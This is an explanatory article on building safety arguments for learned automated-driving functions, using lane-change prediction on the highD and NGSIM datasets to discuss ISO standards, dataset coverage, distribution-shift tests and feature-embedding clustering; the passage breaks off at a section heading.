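# Combining several validation methods in the safety argument for a learned function

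## Why can a learned function not simply be checked against its requirements?

A learned function, also called a data-driven function, gets its input-output behaviour from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. In a partly automated car, one such function may find pedestrians in a camera image while another predicts what the vehicle in the next lane will do. If a wrong output can hurt someone, the car's developers need a safety argument, which is a structured case, built from claims, reasoning and evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. For ordinary software, much of the evidence comes from checking the program against written requirements. A learned function has few written requirements, and often none that define the correct output. No single test makes up for this lack, so engineers have begun to base one safety argument on several kinds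 of check, including checks on the data, the features a network has learned and the design of the algorithm.

### Rules and examples

De Candido (2023), in *Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity*, a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, contrasts two ways of obtaining a function. In the model-driven way, an engineer derives it from physical rules, much as one can work out a braking distance from speed and friction. In the data-driven way, the engineer picks a family of functions

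f: X → Y, x ↦ f(x; P)

where x is an input, Y is the set of possible outputs and P holds a large number of adjustable parameters. The engineer also needs a collection of M worked examples, D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_M, y_M)}. An optimiser then changes P step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs on D lie from the given answers. What comes out depends on the family of functions, on the loss and the optimiser, and on the examples. None of these states what the output should be for an input that is not in D.

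Engineers turn to learning mostly where nobody can write the specification, so this gap is seldom an oversight. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) compare two requirements. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" is exact enough to program, with lidar or radar and some signal processing, but "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" is not, because no list of necessary and sufficient conditions defines a pedestrian. Two legs, two arms, a torso and a head would describe most pedestrians but miss a person in a wheelchair. Salay and Czarnecki recommend that developers program whatever they can specify and use learning for the rest. Sometimes the obstacle requirement can replace the pedestrian one, since a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids pedestrians, but not when the car must hit one of two obstacles and has to detect which one is a person.

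### The lane-change task

De Candido uses lane-change prediction on a motorway as the test case throughout. It is a smaller problem than recognising pedestrians and easier to understand as a whole. The software of an automated car often runs as a chain of modules for sensing, perception, prediction and planning. The lane-change function is part of the prediction module. It relies on perception to turn the sensor data into a list of surrounding vehicles and track each one over time, and it predicts whether and when one of them will change lanes. An early prediction gives the automated car time for a safe evasive manoeuvre and its passengers a smoother ride.

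The function can use twelve quantities at each time step. Four are the tracked vehicle's speed and acceleration, each measured along and across the road. Two are its distances to the left and right lane markings. The other six are its distances to the vehicles ahead and behind in its own lane, the lane to the left and the lane to the right. If one of these vehicles is absent, De Candido enters a maximum value such as 200 metres.

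De Candido leaves out the distances to the lane markings in the experiments on learned features, so ten quantities remain. The recordings have 25 time steps per second. De Candido takes the six seconds before each manoeuvre, which is 150 steps, and cuts them into three windows of two seconds. The network receives one window at a time, as a grid of 10 by 50 numbers, and assigns it to one of seven classes.

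| Window before the manoeuvre | Vehicle then moves left | Vehicle then moves right | Vehicle stays in lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 seconds | L3 | R3 | K |
| 4 to 2 seconds | L2 | R2 | K |
| 2 to 0 seconds | L1 | R1 | K |

The examples come from two public collections, highD and NGSIM. For highD, researchers flew a drone above six stretches of German motorway and recorded more than 16 hours of traffic with thousands of lane changes. For the American collection NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), cameras on tall buildings filmed US Highway 101 and Interstate 80 for about an hour and a half in total, with a few hundred lane changes on each road. In both projects, software found and tracked the vehicles in the video, so a network's inputs and the answers used to score it both depend on that software's output. De Candido obtains 21,854 windows from highD after balancing the classes.

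### Is "predict lane changes correctly" a requirement?

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a function meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that it does what its intended use needs. The software engineer Barry Boehm expressed these as the questions "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" For the lane-change network, verification might confirm that an answer always arrives within a set number of milliseconds, while validation has to establish that the answers are useful to a car that must react to them.

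Verification and validation have never been quite as separate as the questions suggest. Course slides from UC Irvine quote Boehm's formal definitions from 1984, in which even validation means evaluating finished software for compliance with the software requirements. The IEEE vocabulary, which De Candido follows, ties validation to the requirements of a specific intended use, which at least leaves room for needs that no document lists. But somebody still has to state those needs in a form that can be tested.

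Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, warned that testing is impossible without a good requirements specification, "because there is nothing to test against". The remedy was to check early whether a test could decide each requirement. "Real-time response to status queries" fails this check, but it passes once the engineers write that the system must answer one type of query within 2 seconds, a second type within 10 seconds and a third within 2 minutes. The complaint was already old by then. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, took an example of an untestable requirement from a 1961 paper, in which a program "shall satisfactorily process all input traffic".

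"The function shall predict lane changes correctly" has the same fault. No function could meet this requirement if it is read literally. Suppose two cars are each behind a slow lorry, with the same speeds and the same gaps around them. After six seconds, the first driver pulls out to the left and the second stays in lane. From six to four seconds before the first driver pulls out, the function receives identical inputs for both cars, but the correct output is L3 for the first and K for the second. Because a function returns the same output for the same input, it must be wrong about one of the cars, however well anyone trains it.

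It also does not help an engineer decide which mistake to accept. Answering "keep" for the first car is perhaps harmless five seconds ahead and dangerous one second ahead. Answering "left" for the second car may make the automated car brake for nothing. Gauerhof (2023), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, a dissertation on pedestrian detection, notes that sudden braking for a nonexistent object can cause a rear-end collision. It is also unclear whether a lane change happens when the driver starts to steer, when a wheel touches the marking, or when the middle of the car crosses it, and how to classify a driver who starts to move over and then changes their mind.

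A version in Boehm's manner might read: "On German motorways in daylight, the function shall give a left-change output at least two seconds before the middle of the vehicle crosses the marking, in 99 of 100 left changes, with at most one false alarm per hour." The figures are invented, though two seconds is not far-fetched, since Gauerhof cites a finding that human drivers can anticipate a lane change more than two seconds before the vehicle ahead leaves its lane, even without a turn signal. The words "on German motorways in daylight" specify an operational design domain, meaning the conditions, such as road type or time of day, in which a driving function has to work.

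That requirement is testable, but unlike the limits on query times, it sets rates over a population of drives. The result of any test therefore depends on which drives the testers recorded. It also depends on the test oracle, the means of deciding whether a test output is right, which for a learned function is usually the labels in the dataset. The requirement does not determine the right output for any particular window of traffic, so an engineer who has met it knows how often the function errs on the recorded roads but has no rule for telling when it errs.

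### What ISO 26262 presupposes

A safety argument consists of requirements, which state what must hold for the system to be safe, evidence, such as test results, and the reasoning that connects them. For the lane-change network, this reasoning would have to show why results on recorded drives support a claim about drives that nobody has recorded yet. A safety case is the document that contains all three parts. Gauerhof calls the reasoning its spine and adds that neither the reasoning nor the evidence is usually perfect, so some uncertainty always remains.

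For road vehicles, the established way to supply the three parts is ISO 26262, the functional safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Engineers first identify hazards and set a safety goal for each, such as preventing unintended acceleration. They then refine the goals into technical requirements and finally into requirements on hardware and software. Part 6, which covers software, follows a V-model (ISO, 2018). The left arm of the V descends from safety requirements through the software architecture to the design of individual units of code. The right arm climbs back through verification of the units and of the integrated software to tests of the complete embedded software. Each step on the right corresponds to a step on the left. When the process works, an engineer can trace a piece of code back to the hazard it helps to prevent.

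The scheme needs the left arm to be complete, but Salay and Czarnecki argue that it cannot be complete for a learned function. They also reject using the training set in its place, because a specification covers every input that satisfies its conditions, possibly infinitely many, whereas a training set lists finitely many cases that may not represent the rest. The most dangerous situations tend to be rare, so the training set contains few examples of them. A good fit to the training set does not count as verification either, because the training procedure is designed to produce that fit.

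Salay and Czarnecki also calculated what share of the software methods recommended in the standard's 2011 edition an engineer could still apply, counting highly recommended methods double and averaging over the standard's four risk levels. With no specification but a readable implementation, 50 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods still apply. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97 per cent of the testing methods still apply but only 26 per cent of the verification methods, because inspections and walkthroughs require people to understand the implementation. A neural network usually lacks both a specification and a readable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki scored these two problems separately, but a method must be usable despite both, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods can remain.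 These shares do not measure how many faults each method finds, but they do show that the problem affects much more than a few clauses of the standard.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an American expert report, reaches much the same view without the count. Its premise is that the data specify the correct functioning of a learned component, and that this specification will always be incomplete. Safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between training examples should get an output between theirs. According to the report, formal proof methods do not scale to large networks, so engineers must rely on testing.

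Some requirements can still be specified and checked. Salay and Czarnecki want developers to state the strongest partial specification they can, for instance an invariant, which is a change to the input that must not affect the output. For lane changes, one might require that the predicted class stay the same when a vehicle 190 metres ahead shifts by a metre. Solvers can sometimes prove such properties. De Candido mentions that researchers did so for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, but knows of no case in automated driving. A proof of this kind covers infinitely many inputs, which no test set does. But it doesn't show that the function predicts lane changes correctly, since a function that always answers "keep" would also meet the requirement.

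Another approach is to leave the learned function unchanged and surround it with a conventional program that blocks unsafe actions, such as driving too close to another car. De Candido accepts that such a safety envelope can keep the whole vehicle within safe limits. But the envelope doesn't show whether the learned function works well, and this still has to be established if the car relies on the function's predictions to react early.

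### From requirements to scenarios

ISO 26262 also fits badly because of its stated scope. It covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and expressly excludes nominal performance (ISO, 2018). A network that runs exactly as trained, on sound hardware, but misses a lane change has not malfunctioned in this sense.

ISO 21448 covers such cases under the term "safety of the intended functionality", which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards due to functional insufficiencies. The specification may be insufficient because engineers failed to say what the vehicle should do, or a component may not perform its task well enough. ISO 21448 does not cover the faults that ISO 26262 addresses, so the two standards complement each other.

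The larger change is in what engineers examine. Under ISO 21448, they look for scenarios in which the function could endanger someone, and for triggering conditions. These are circumstances in the surroundings that expose a weakness of the system and produce hazardous behaviour. Roadworks with temporary markings might be a triggering condition for the lane-change network. Scenarios fall into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Engineers can test the known hazardous scenarios directly. Nobody can list the unknown ones, and the standard's table of contents shows a separate clause for evaluating their remaining risk (ISO, 2022).

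This suits learned functions better, since one can ask where a function fails without fully specifying what it should do. Gauerhof quotes an annex to the standard, according to which machine learning is used mainly where a full specification is not possible. The standard offers less guidance on developing the learned component itself. Salay and Czarnecki, writing while it was still a draft, observed that it worked at the level of hazards and whole vehicles and had no counterpart to the software requirements of Part 6. Gauerhof, using the later text, still found that neither standard explicitly states how to ensure the safety of a learned function. De Candido's criticism that ISO 21448 deals mainly with driver assistance concerns the preliminary 2019 version, since withdrawn by ISO. The 2022 standard applies to automation levels 1 to 5, up to fully driverless vehicles.

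Both standards are under revision as of December 2026. The second edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, remains in force, and the third is a working draft. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the safety certification company UL, announced that the new edition would tailor Part 6 to machine learning and was expected in 2027. That date has since slipped to the second quarter of 2028, according to *Automotive Standards Update* (2026), from the consultancy Omnex. The first edition of ISO 21448, from 2022, is current, and work on its successor began in October 2025, according to the *Road vehicles* project page of DIN, the German standards institute. Standards bodies have also produced separate documents for machine learning. For now, an engineer who must argue that a lane-change network is safe has a developed method for software with complete requirements and a general framework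 for thinking about dangerous scenarios, but must find much of the evidence elsewhere.

### Validation by diversity

Machine learning researchers mostly compare methods by scores such as accuracy on a test set. Gauerhof explains why such a ranking is not enough evidence of safety. The best available method may still not be good enough, and one with a lower average score may be safe if it meets the safety requirements. An engineer who wants to know more than the score has to examine the function in other ways.

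De Candido identifies three targets for validation: the data, the features and the design of the algorithm. Validating the data means checking whether the recordings cover the conditions in which the car will drive, or whether there is a distribution shift, a difference between the statistical distribution of the training data and that of the data met later. A network trained on German motorways and sold in the United States could face such a shift, which can be studied with highD and NGSIM. To validate the features, an engineer can examine how the network represents traffic internally. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the last layer computes the output from the feature embedding, the vector of activations in the second-to-last layer. The engineer can check whether windows of similar traffic have embeddings that are close together. Validating the design means checking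 whether a person can follow how the algorithm gets from input to decision and can give reasons for the choice of its settings.

The dissertation develops methods for each target and proposes using them together, an approach it calls "validation by diversity". De Candido does not try to rank the methods, reasoning that each investigates or improves a different aspect of the function, so a direct comparison makes little sense and an engineer is better off having several available. Gauerhof, working on pedestrian detection, similarly concludes that no single method can assure the safety of a learned perception function, so safety has to be addressed at every stage of development, from requirements and data to testing.

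This claim is modest and plausible. A check on the recordings can reveal that one country's traffic is missing, which inspecting the algorithm's design would not. De Candido also lets engineers use the methods alone or together, with or without a formal safety case. But methods that examine different aspects can still fail for the same reason. If an engineer runs all three kinds of check on the same recordings with the same labels, a flaw in the software that tracked the vehicles can distort the results of all three.

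## What can checks on the data show?

An engineer can start by examining the recordings used to train the lane-change network. If someone has listed the conditions the recordings should include, the engineer can find missing ones just by counting. To find conditions that occur in the wrong proportions, the engineer has to compare the recordings statistically with other recordings.

### Requirements for a dataset

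Developers can write requirements for the data even when they cannot fully specify the behaviour, as with a lane change. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) group these requirements under relevance to the operating environment, completeness across its conditions, accuracy of the labels and processing, and balance between the classes. Their worked example is a detector for British road signs, built from photographs taken in Germany. Relevance requires that every sign in the images also exists on UK roads, so the developers must find and remove those that do not. For completeness, they tabulate levels of rain, fog, glare and other conditions, find too few images of heavy rain, and add synthetic ones. For accuracy, they train the people who label the images and check a random sample of their work.

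Paterson and colleagues also want the data for the final verification to be collected independently of the developers and to contain a larger share of difficult cases than occurs naturally. Such data are good for finding faults, but the error rate on them is not an estimate of the error rate on the road.

These requirements are testable in Boehm's sense once someone has decided how much is enough, but the standards give little help with that decision. Sahu and Carlan (2024) point out in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that ISO 21448 calls for datasets that approximate the real world but offers no practical guidance on collecting them. The same problem arises in aviation, where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that data are complete and representative, but its guidance does not specify how to quantify either property, according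 to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026).

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a measure of completeness. They divide the range of each parameter of the operational design domain into bins and consider every combination of bins. They then strike out the combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety. A remaining combination counts as covered if at least one data point falls into it, and coverage is

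r = (number of covered combinations) / (number of required combinations).

They accept only r = 1. Anything less produces a list of missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new scenarios to run.

The number of combinations of bins grows very fast. The case study is VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. With 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed and 60 for the time to closest approach, there are 6,144,000 combinations, over three times the 1.97 million rows in the database. Some combinations can be excluded on physical grounds. For example, an aircraft far above cannot become a threat within a few seconds. Such exclusions remove roughly 60 per cent of the combinations.

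For the lane-change network, dividing ten quantities into only five bins each would give 9,765,625 combinations at a single time step. A weaker measure, k-projection coverage, requires only that every combination of any k conditions occurs somewhere in the data. With k = 2, the ten quantities form 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, so 1,125 combinations need an example. Sahu and Carlan use this measure, along with others, to choose additional test data for a stop-sign recogniser and a railway-track detector. Measured performance fell on both enlarged test sets, which they count as a success because the new data exposed weaknesses that the old data had missed.

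Stefani and colleagues call full coverage a prerequisite for correct behaviour but not a guarantee, because the function may still fail on the example that covers a combination. A combination with one example also counts as covered, just like one with a thousand, although a network trained on the data will treat them very differently.

### Same domain, different traffic

"A motorway with clear lane markings, in daytime" is a reasonable operational design domain (ODD), and De Candido observes that the highD and NGSIM datasets both satisfy it. Yet vehicles in highD drive faster on average and keep larger distances from each other. The description limits where and when the function may operate but does not specify how often each speed or gap occurs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) distinguishes "in-ODD" inputs, which lie within the stated domain, from "in-distribution"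 inputs, which are consistent with what was considered during learning. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the boundaries engineers set for a whole system do not always match the data boundaries that matter for its learned part.

The theory treats each example as a draw from a joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs x and labels y. Two datasets A and B differ by a distribution shift if p_A(x, y) ≠ p_B(x, y). The joint distribution factors in two ways,

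p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y),

and the usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

In a covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For instance, German drivers may travel faster than American ones, while a given pattern of speeds and gaps leads to a lane change equally often in both countries.

In a prior-probability shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. For example, lane changes may be rarer on one road than on another but look alike on both. In highD, 5.88 per cent of the scenarios are lane changes to the left and 6.69 per cent are lane changes to the right. In NGSIM, the shares are 2.53 and 0.81 per cent, so lane changes are rarer overall and more of them go left than right.

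In a concept shift, p(y|x) or p(x|y) changes. De Candido gives the example of a country that drives on the left, where different traffic patterns precede a lane change to the left. The spread of automated vehicles could have a similar effect over time if they change lanes differently from human drivers.

These definitions overlap. By Bayes' rule, p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y), so a change in p(x) alone normally changes p(x|y) as well. If Germans drive faster in general, they also drive faster just before a left change, and under the definition above, this would already be a concept shift. Under a pure covariate shift, an engineer can keep the old examples and give more weight to those that resemble the new traffic, but if p(y|x) has changed, the old labels are wrong for the new road and no weighting will correct them.

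Some differences between highD and NGSIM come from the recording rather than the traffic. NGSIM uses imperial units and 10 time steps per second, while highD uses metric units and 25. De Candido converts the units, downsamples highD to 10 steps per second, and balances the manoeuvres, which leaves 2,274 scenarios of each kind in highD and 500 of each in NGSIM. Balancing removes the prior-probability shift between the two datasets but creates one between each dataset and the road it was recorded on, where 87 per cent (highD) or 97 per cent (NGSIM) of the scenarios were lane keeping.

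### Maximum mean discrepancy

De Candido then tests whether a shift remains after this preparation. Each sample is a six-second scenario with 60 time steps and ten quantities. The null hypothesis is that the scenarios in A and B come from the same distribution, P = Q.

The first test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define as

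MMD = sup over f in F of ( E[f(x)] − E[f(x′)] ), with x from P and x′ from Q.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the two distributions in the average of any function from a family F. If F contained only the average speed of a scenario, the test would miss the difference between two datasets with equal speeds but different gaps. If F contained every possible function, some function would separate any two finite samples, even from the same road. Gretton and colleagues take F from a space of functions defined by a kernel k, which measures the similarity between two data points. For suitable kernels, including the Gaussian one that De Candido uses, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

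With such a family nobody has to carry out the search, because the squared MMD can be estimated from pairwise similarities alone. For M scenarios x in A and M′ scenarios x′ in B, the estimate is

MMD² = [1 / (M(M−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / (M′(M′−1))] Σ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2 / (MM′)] Σ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ),

where the first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j. The Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²) equals 1 for identical scenarios and approaches 0 for very different ones. The formula therefore adds the average similarity within A to the average similarity within B, and subtracts twice the average similarity between A and B. If both datasets come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero.

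How close is close enough depends on the data, so De Candido estimates it by resampling:

1. Compute the estimate for the real datasets A and B.
2. Pool all the scenarios, divide them at random into two new sets, and compute the estimate again.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, to find out which values occur when the division means nothing.
4. Take the share of these values that are at least as large as the one from step 1. This is the p-value, and a p-value below 0.05 leads to rejection of the null hypothesis.

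When De Candido compares highD with NGSIM, the p-value is 0.001. It is also 0.001 for left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping separately. In the plots, the estimates multiplied by the sample size are mostly in single digits for random divisions, but between about 650 and 850 for the two real datasets. When De Candido splits a single dataset in two, the test detects no shift, with p-values of 0.73 for highD and 0.45 for NGSIM.

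A p-value is a poor guide to the size of a difference, because it measures how surprising the difference would be by chance. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a small local shift with a large global one in synthetic data. The MMD test gave a p-value of 0.016 for both. The test used only 60 to 80 random divisions of the data, and with so few, the p-value cannot go much lower, however large the shift.

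### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

The second test gives a number that is easier to interpret. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The tester takes equal numbers of samples from A and B, labels those from A with 0 and those from B with 1, shuffles them, and sets some aside for testing. The tester then trains a classifier on the rest to predict which dataset a sample came from, and compares its accuracy on the samples set aside with the accuracy of guessing. If the datasets have the same distribution, the classifier cannot tell them apart and should be right about half the time.

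De Candido trained a small neural network in this way, ten times for each comparison.

| Comparison | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| highD and NGSIM, all scenarios | 97.25% |
| highD and NGSIM, left changes only | 95.35% |
| highD and NGSIM, right changes only | 94.25% |
| highD and NGSIM, lane keeping only | 94.40% |
| Two parts of highD, all scenarios or one manoeuvre | 48.5% to 49.7% |
| Two parts of NGSIM, all scenarios or one manoeuvre | 45.2% to 51.5% |

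The comparisons within one dataset are useful mainly for checking the test itself. If De Candido divided the scenarios at random, both parts have the same distribution, and the classifier should fail to tell them apart. A random division also puts scenarios from both NGSIM roads into both parts, so it cannot reveal a difference between the roads. De Candido nevertheless takes the result as support for merging the two roads into one dataset. Testing for a difference would require training a classifier to tell US Highway 101 from Interstate 80.

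Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that, under the null hypothesis of no shift, the accuracy on n test samples is approximately normal, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). NGSIM has 1,500 balanced scenarios, so a comparison can use at most 3,000 samples, and setting aside a fifth for testing gives n = 600. The standard deviation is then √(1/2400) ≈ 0.020. An accuracy of 54 per cent is almost two standard deviations above chance, and guessing would reach it about one time in forty. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, an accuracy above roughly 53.4 per cent indicates a shift.

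De Candido quotes the same normal distribution but suggests rejecting the null hypothesis when accuracy exceeds a preset threshold, giving 90 per cent as an example, which is nearly 20 standard deviations above chance. The choice of threshold makes no difference for highD and NGSIM, because they differ so much that any threshold would work. Used as a general rule, a 90 per cent threshold would miss most shifts that engineers are likely to meet. Lu and colleagues applied the classifier test to recordings from automated cars on real roads, all running the same software version. The classifier's accuracy was far below 90 per cent in both of their comparisons, at 53.3 per cent for recordings from different weeks in one region and 66.5 per cent for recordings from different regions in the same week.

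The accuracy also indicates how large the shift is. Lu and colleagues show that twice the excess over 50 per cent is a lower bound on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any one set of scenarios. An accuracy of 66.5 per cent thus implies, apart from sampling error, that some set of scenarios is at least 33 percentage points more common in one region than in the other. For highD and NGSIM, the corresponding figure is 94.5 points. These figures are only lower bounds, so a weak classifier can understate the shift.

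A small test set can also hide a shift. If the true accuracy is 53.3 per cent, as between the two weeks, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the test's power gives only about an even chance of detecting the shift with 600 test samples. An accuracy near 50 per cent is therefore weak evidence that two datasets are alike unless the engineer also reports how small a shift the test could have found.

Neither test shows where a difference comes from. The higher speeds and larger gaps in highD surely explain part of it. But a drone and a row of rooftop cameras, each with its own tracking software, may also leave different traces in the measured speeds and accelerations, and a classifier could use those too. Looking at the scenarios that the classifier assigns most confidently can help identify the source. Lu and colleagues searched for groups of similar scenarios that were more common in one period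 than in another, and found U-turns, large vehicles cutting in and temporary roadworks, which are specific enough for an engineer to act on.

### What the shift does to lane-change networks

De Candido trained ten network designs on one dataset and tested them on both datasets to measure the effect on the function itself. Each window lasts three seconds, with 10 time steps per second, and there are now five classes: two for left lane changes, two for right lane changes and one for lane keeping.

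Almost all of the ten designs trained on highD scored above 95 per cent on highD scenarios they had not trained on, but all ten scored below 35 per cent on NGSIM. De Candido reports an average fall of 72 per cent without specifying whether this is relative to the original accuracy or in percentage points. Either way, average accuracy on NGSIM was roughly 25 per cent. If the test windows keep the proportions of the balanced scenarios, a third of them are lane keeping, so a function that always output "keep" would score higher than that average.

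In the other direction, the average fall was 25 per cent. The networks trained on NGSIM did not score particularly well on that dataset, so their scores had less room to fall, and the smaller fall does not make NGSIM the better training set. De Candido suggests that the dataset may be too small for these networks. The results also varied more between designs. A plain fully connected network had the largest fall, and one of the convolutional designs was nearly as accurate on highD as on NGSIM.

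The 95 per cent figure matters most for a safety argument because an engineer with only highD would report it. It correctly measures performance on the six stretches of motorway that the training scenarios also came from, but it doesn't indicate performance on a road in California. A smaller loss is common even when researchers try to avoid a shift. De Candido cites image recognition research in which a new test set was built by following the original collection procedure, and leading classifiers were about 10 per cent less accurate on it.

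### Learning the new road without forgetting the old one

An engineer who finds a shift can try to correct it by fine-tuning the network, which means continuing to train it on data from the new road. De Candido finds that a network trained on highD and then fine-tuned in the ordinary way on NGSIM performs about as well on NGSIM as one trained on NGSIM from the start, but also about as poorly on highD. Researchers call this loss of performance on the original data catastrophic forgetting.

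De Candido's method adds a second term to the loss:

L = (1 − ζ) · L_ce + ζ · L_dist, with 0 ≤ ζ < 1.

The first term, L_ce, is the ordinary classification loss on the new data. The second, L_dist, compares the network being trained with a frozen copy of the original. Each new example goes through both networks, and L_dist is the average squared distance between their feature embeddings, the activations in the second-to-last layer. With ζ = 0 the method is ordinary fine-tuning. As ζ approaches 1, the network can adapt only in ways that keep its representation of traffic close to the original.

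Varying ζ trades performance on the old road against performance on the new one. With ζ close to 1, the networks transferred from highD to NGSIM kept their accuracy on highD and gained some on NGSIM. The method needs the original network but none of the original data, which helps if, as De Candido mentions, the law forbids exporting recordings from the country where they were made.

The method needs labelled examples from the new road. The engineer also has to choose ζ, which is a safety decision. A car sold only in the United States has little need for accuracy on German motorways, while one that crosses borders needs accuracy on both the old and new roads and may be better off with two networks. Fine-tuning with any ζ produces a new function, and test results for the old one do not automatically apply to it.

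### Harmless shifts, harmful shifts and missing traffic

Both two-sample tests check for any difference between datasets, important or not. For example, the week-to-week shift that Lu and colleagues detected was statistically clear, but the share of recordings with uncomfortable driving differed by only 0.16 percentage points (6.24 and 6.08 per cent). *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) notes that much of the literature on detecting shifts does not target those that significantly change performance. Accuracy and safety can also move in opposite directions. In one comparison in *SafeShift* (2023), a study of predicting the paths of road users, accuracy was slightly worse on the shifted data, but the collision rate was lower.

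Recent work therefore tries to detect harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if it raises a model's average error too far above its normal level, and describes a test for such shifts that limits false alarms. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on models for tabular data, describes a method that raises an alarm only if a signal for shift and a signal for harm are both high. The harm signal can only cancel alarms, so harmless shifts cannot cause more false alarms than they would with the shift signal alone, but it may also cancel justified alarms.

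In most applications, errors are hard to measure after deployment because nobody knows the right answers. Some methods use a second model to estimate the first one's errors, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports in its overview of work from 2024 and 2025. Lane-change predictions are easier to check, since within six seconds the other vehicle has either changed lanes or not. A car could compare each prediction with what happened and keep a running error rate, to the extent that its tracking is reliable.

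With 20 test samples, a classifier test needs an accuracy of about 68 per cent for the result to be significant, so a car that has just crossed a border could detect only a large shift until it has collected more cases. *LOTTERY* (2026) addresses this situation, in which the reference dataset is large but only a handful of new samples are available.

Wrong labels are harder to notice. Neither two-sample test uses the lane-change labels, except to select scenarios of one manoeuvre. If the tracking software recorded every lane change half a second late in both datasets, the tests would give the same results as with correct labels, and a network that had learned the delay would score well on both datasets.

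Traffic that is missing from both datasets cannot affect a comparison between them. Suppose neither contains a driver going the wrong way or a motorcyclist riding between two lanes. The classifier could score 50 per cent, and the engineer could correctly conclude that the datasets have the same distribution, even though the network has never been trained on either case. Reweighting the data does not help, because there are no examples to give more weight to. A coverage check can find the gap only if someone included these cases when defining the parameters of the domain.

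## What can the learned features show?

Comparing recordings helps an engineer judge what a network could have learned, but the network may have learned something else. Two lane-change networks trained on the same data can reach nearly the same accuracy and still represent traffic differently. De Candido looks for such differences in the feature embeddings, the activations that feed the last layer.

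The last layer only computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. The network can therefore classify well only if its earlier layers have already moved windows of different classes into different regions, with flat boundaries between them. To confirm that the embeddings contain the necessary information, De Candido replaced the last layer with a much simpler classifier, which gives each window the most common class among the five training windows with the nearest embeddings. Its accuracy was within about five percentage points of the full network's for all ten network designs tested.

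### Clusters and classes

For this check, the engineer takes windows that were not used in training, runs them through the network, records their embeddings and groups these with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means places k centres at random, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It does not use the class labels, so if its groups match the true classes, the network has put similar traffic close together.

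The engineer cannot measure the match by counting equal labels, because the cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 4 may contain the windows of class L1. The Rand index avoids this problem by comparing pairs of windows. A pair counts as an agreement if its two windows share both class and cluster, or if they share neither. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) also corrects for the agreement expected from random groups. It equals 1 for a perfect match, is about 0 for random groups and can be negative, as *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) notes.

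Let n_ij be the number of windows of class i in cluster j, and let C(m, 2) = m(m − 1)/2 be the number of pairs among m windows. Then

ARI = (S − E) / (½(A + B) − E), with E = A·B / C(n, 2).

Here S is the sum of C(n_ij, 2) over the whole table, which is the number of pairs of windows that share both class and cluster. A is the number of pairs that share a class, B is the number that share a cluster, and n is the total number of windows. E is the value of S expected by chance.

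Suppose an engineer has six windows, three of each class:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left change | 3 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 1 | 2 |

Three pairs of left changes and one pair of lane-keeping windows share both class and cluster, so S = 4. The rows give A = 3 + 3 = 6. The columns, with four and two windows, give B = 6 + 1 = 7. There are 15 pairs in total, so E = 42/15 = 2.8, and

ARI = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) ≈ 0.32.

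Yet five of the six windows, or 83 per cent, are in the expected cluster. The one misplaced window makes five pairs wrong, three because it is grouped with the left changes and two because it is separated from the other lane-keeping windows. De Candido prints the correct formula but describes the index as the percentage of samples whose cluster and class labels agree. A reader who read 0.32 as that percentage would think the clustering far worse than it is.

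### Ten designs with similar accuracy

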